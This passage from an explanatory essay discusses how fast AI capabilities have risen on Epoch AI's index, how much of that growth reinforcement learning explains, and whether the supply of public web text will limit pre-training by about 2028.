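AI capabilities have nevertheless improved faster since then. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. The best score rose by 11.5 points in the five months from June, when it was 162.5, which is about twice the earlier pace.

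Reinforcement learning is probably a large part of the reason. In this later stage of training, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful approaches more likely. The model generates the text it trains on, so the number of unique tokens on the web does not directly limit this stage.

DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on the same pre-trained model but gave R1 much more reinforcement learning, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of that extra training. On Epoch AI's index, V3 scores 133.1 and R1, released less than a month later, scores 139.7. The 6.6-point gain equals more than a year of progress at the rate for models without reasoning, and it required no new pre-training run. The wider comparison of 14 points with 6 is weaker evidence, because companies also improved pre-training and moved much of their effort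 to reasoning models.

The estimate of public text also excludes private data. Villalobos and colleagues doubted that developers could use private messages on a large scale, because of legal problems and because rival companies hold them. Developers can still commission work from experts or license company records, but they rarely publish how much of either they use. The scaling laws for repeated text cover neither private data nor reinforcement learning, so they cannot forecast a finished model's capabilities.

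### Will text still become a limit?

The argument that it will rests on growth rates. The supply of web text grows by about 3 percent a year, while compute-optimal training needs 2.2 times as much each year. Against such growth, even a large one-off gain buys little time:

| Gain | Time before demand catches up |
|---|---|
| Repetition that makes text worth 2 to 5 times as much | 0.9 to 2 years |
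| Training methods that need a fifth of the data | 2 years |
| Larger models on fixed text, worth 100 times the computation | 2.9 years |

The 300 trillion tokens already include the first gain. The other two overlap, because the fivefold saving that Kim and colleagues estimated depends on very large models and ensembles. That saving also may not hold for trillions of tokens. Reinforcement learning may be limited too, since it works best on tasks with answers that a program can check, and it starts from what the model learned in pre-training.

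The opposing argument is that developers have had little reason to use text sparingly until now. Villalobos and colleagues point out that leading laboratories spend far more on computing than on data. They expect that to change as text becomes scarce, with more money going into synthetic text, other kinds of data and more efficient training, and they expect some of these efforts to succeed. AI could also speed up the work. Patel and Han cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who noted that many past improvements in training data are the kind that automated researchers could find by changing the data and testing the resulting model.

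The growth argument is convincing for pre-training on public text. Developers who keep enlarging their models will probably have to repeat or supplement that text by about 2028, and those who train small models on a lot of text may be doing so already. The argument is much weaker as a forecast for AI as a whole, because the index has risen fastest while some developers may already have been short of new text, and because reinforcement learning can keep adding ability to a model whose pre-training loss has stopped falling. A field with 1 billion tokens and no checkable tasks can't rely on reinforcement learning in this way, so the shortage of data limits the finished model much more directly.
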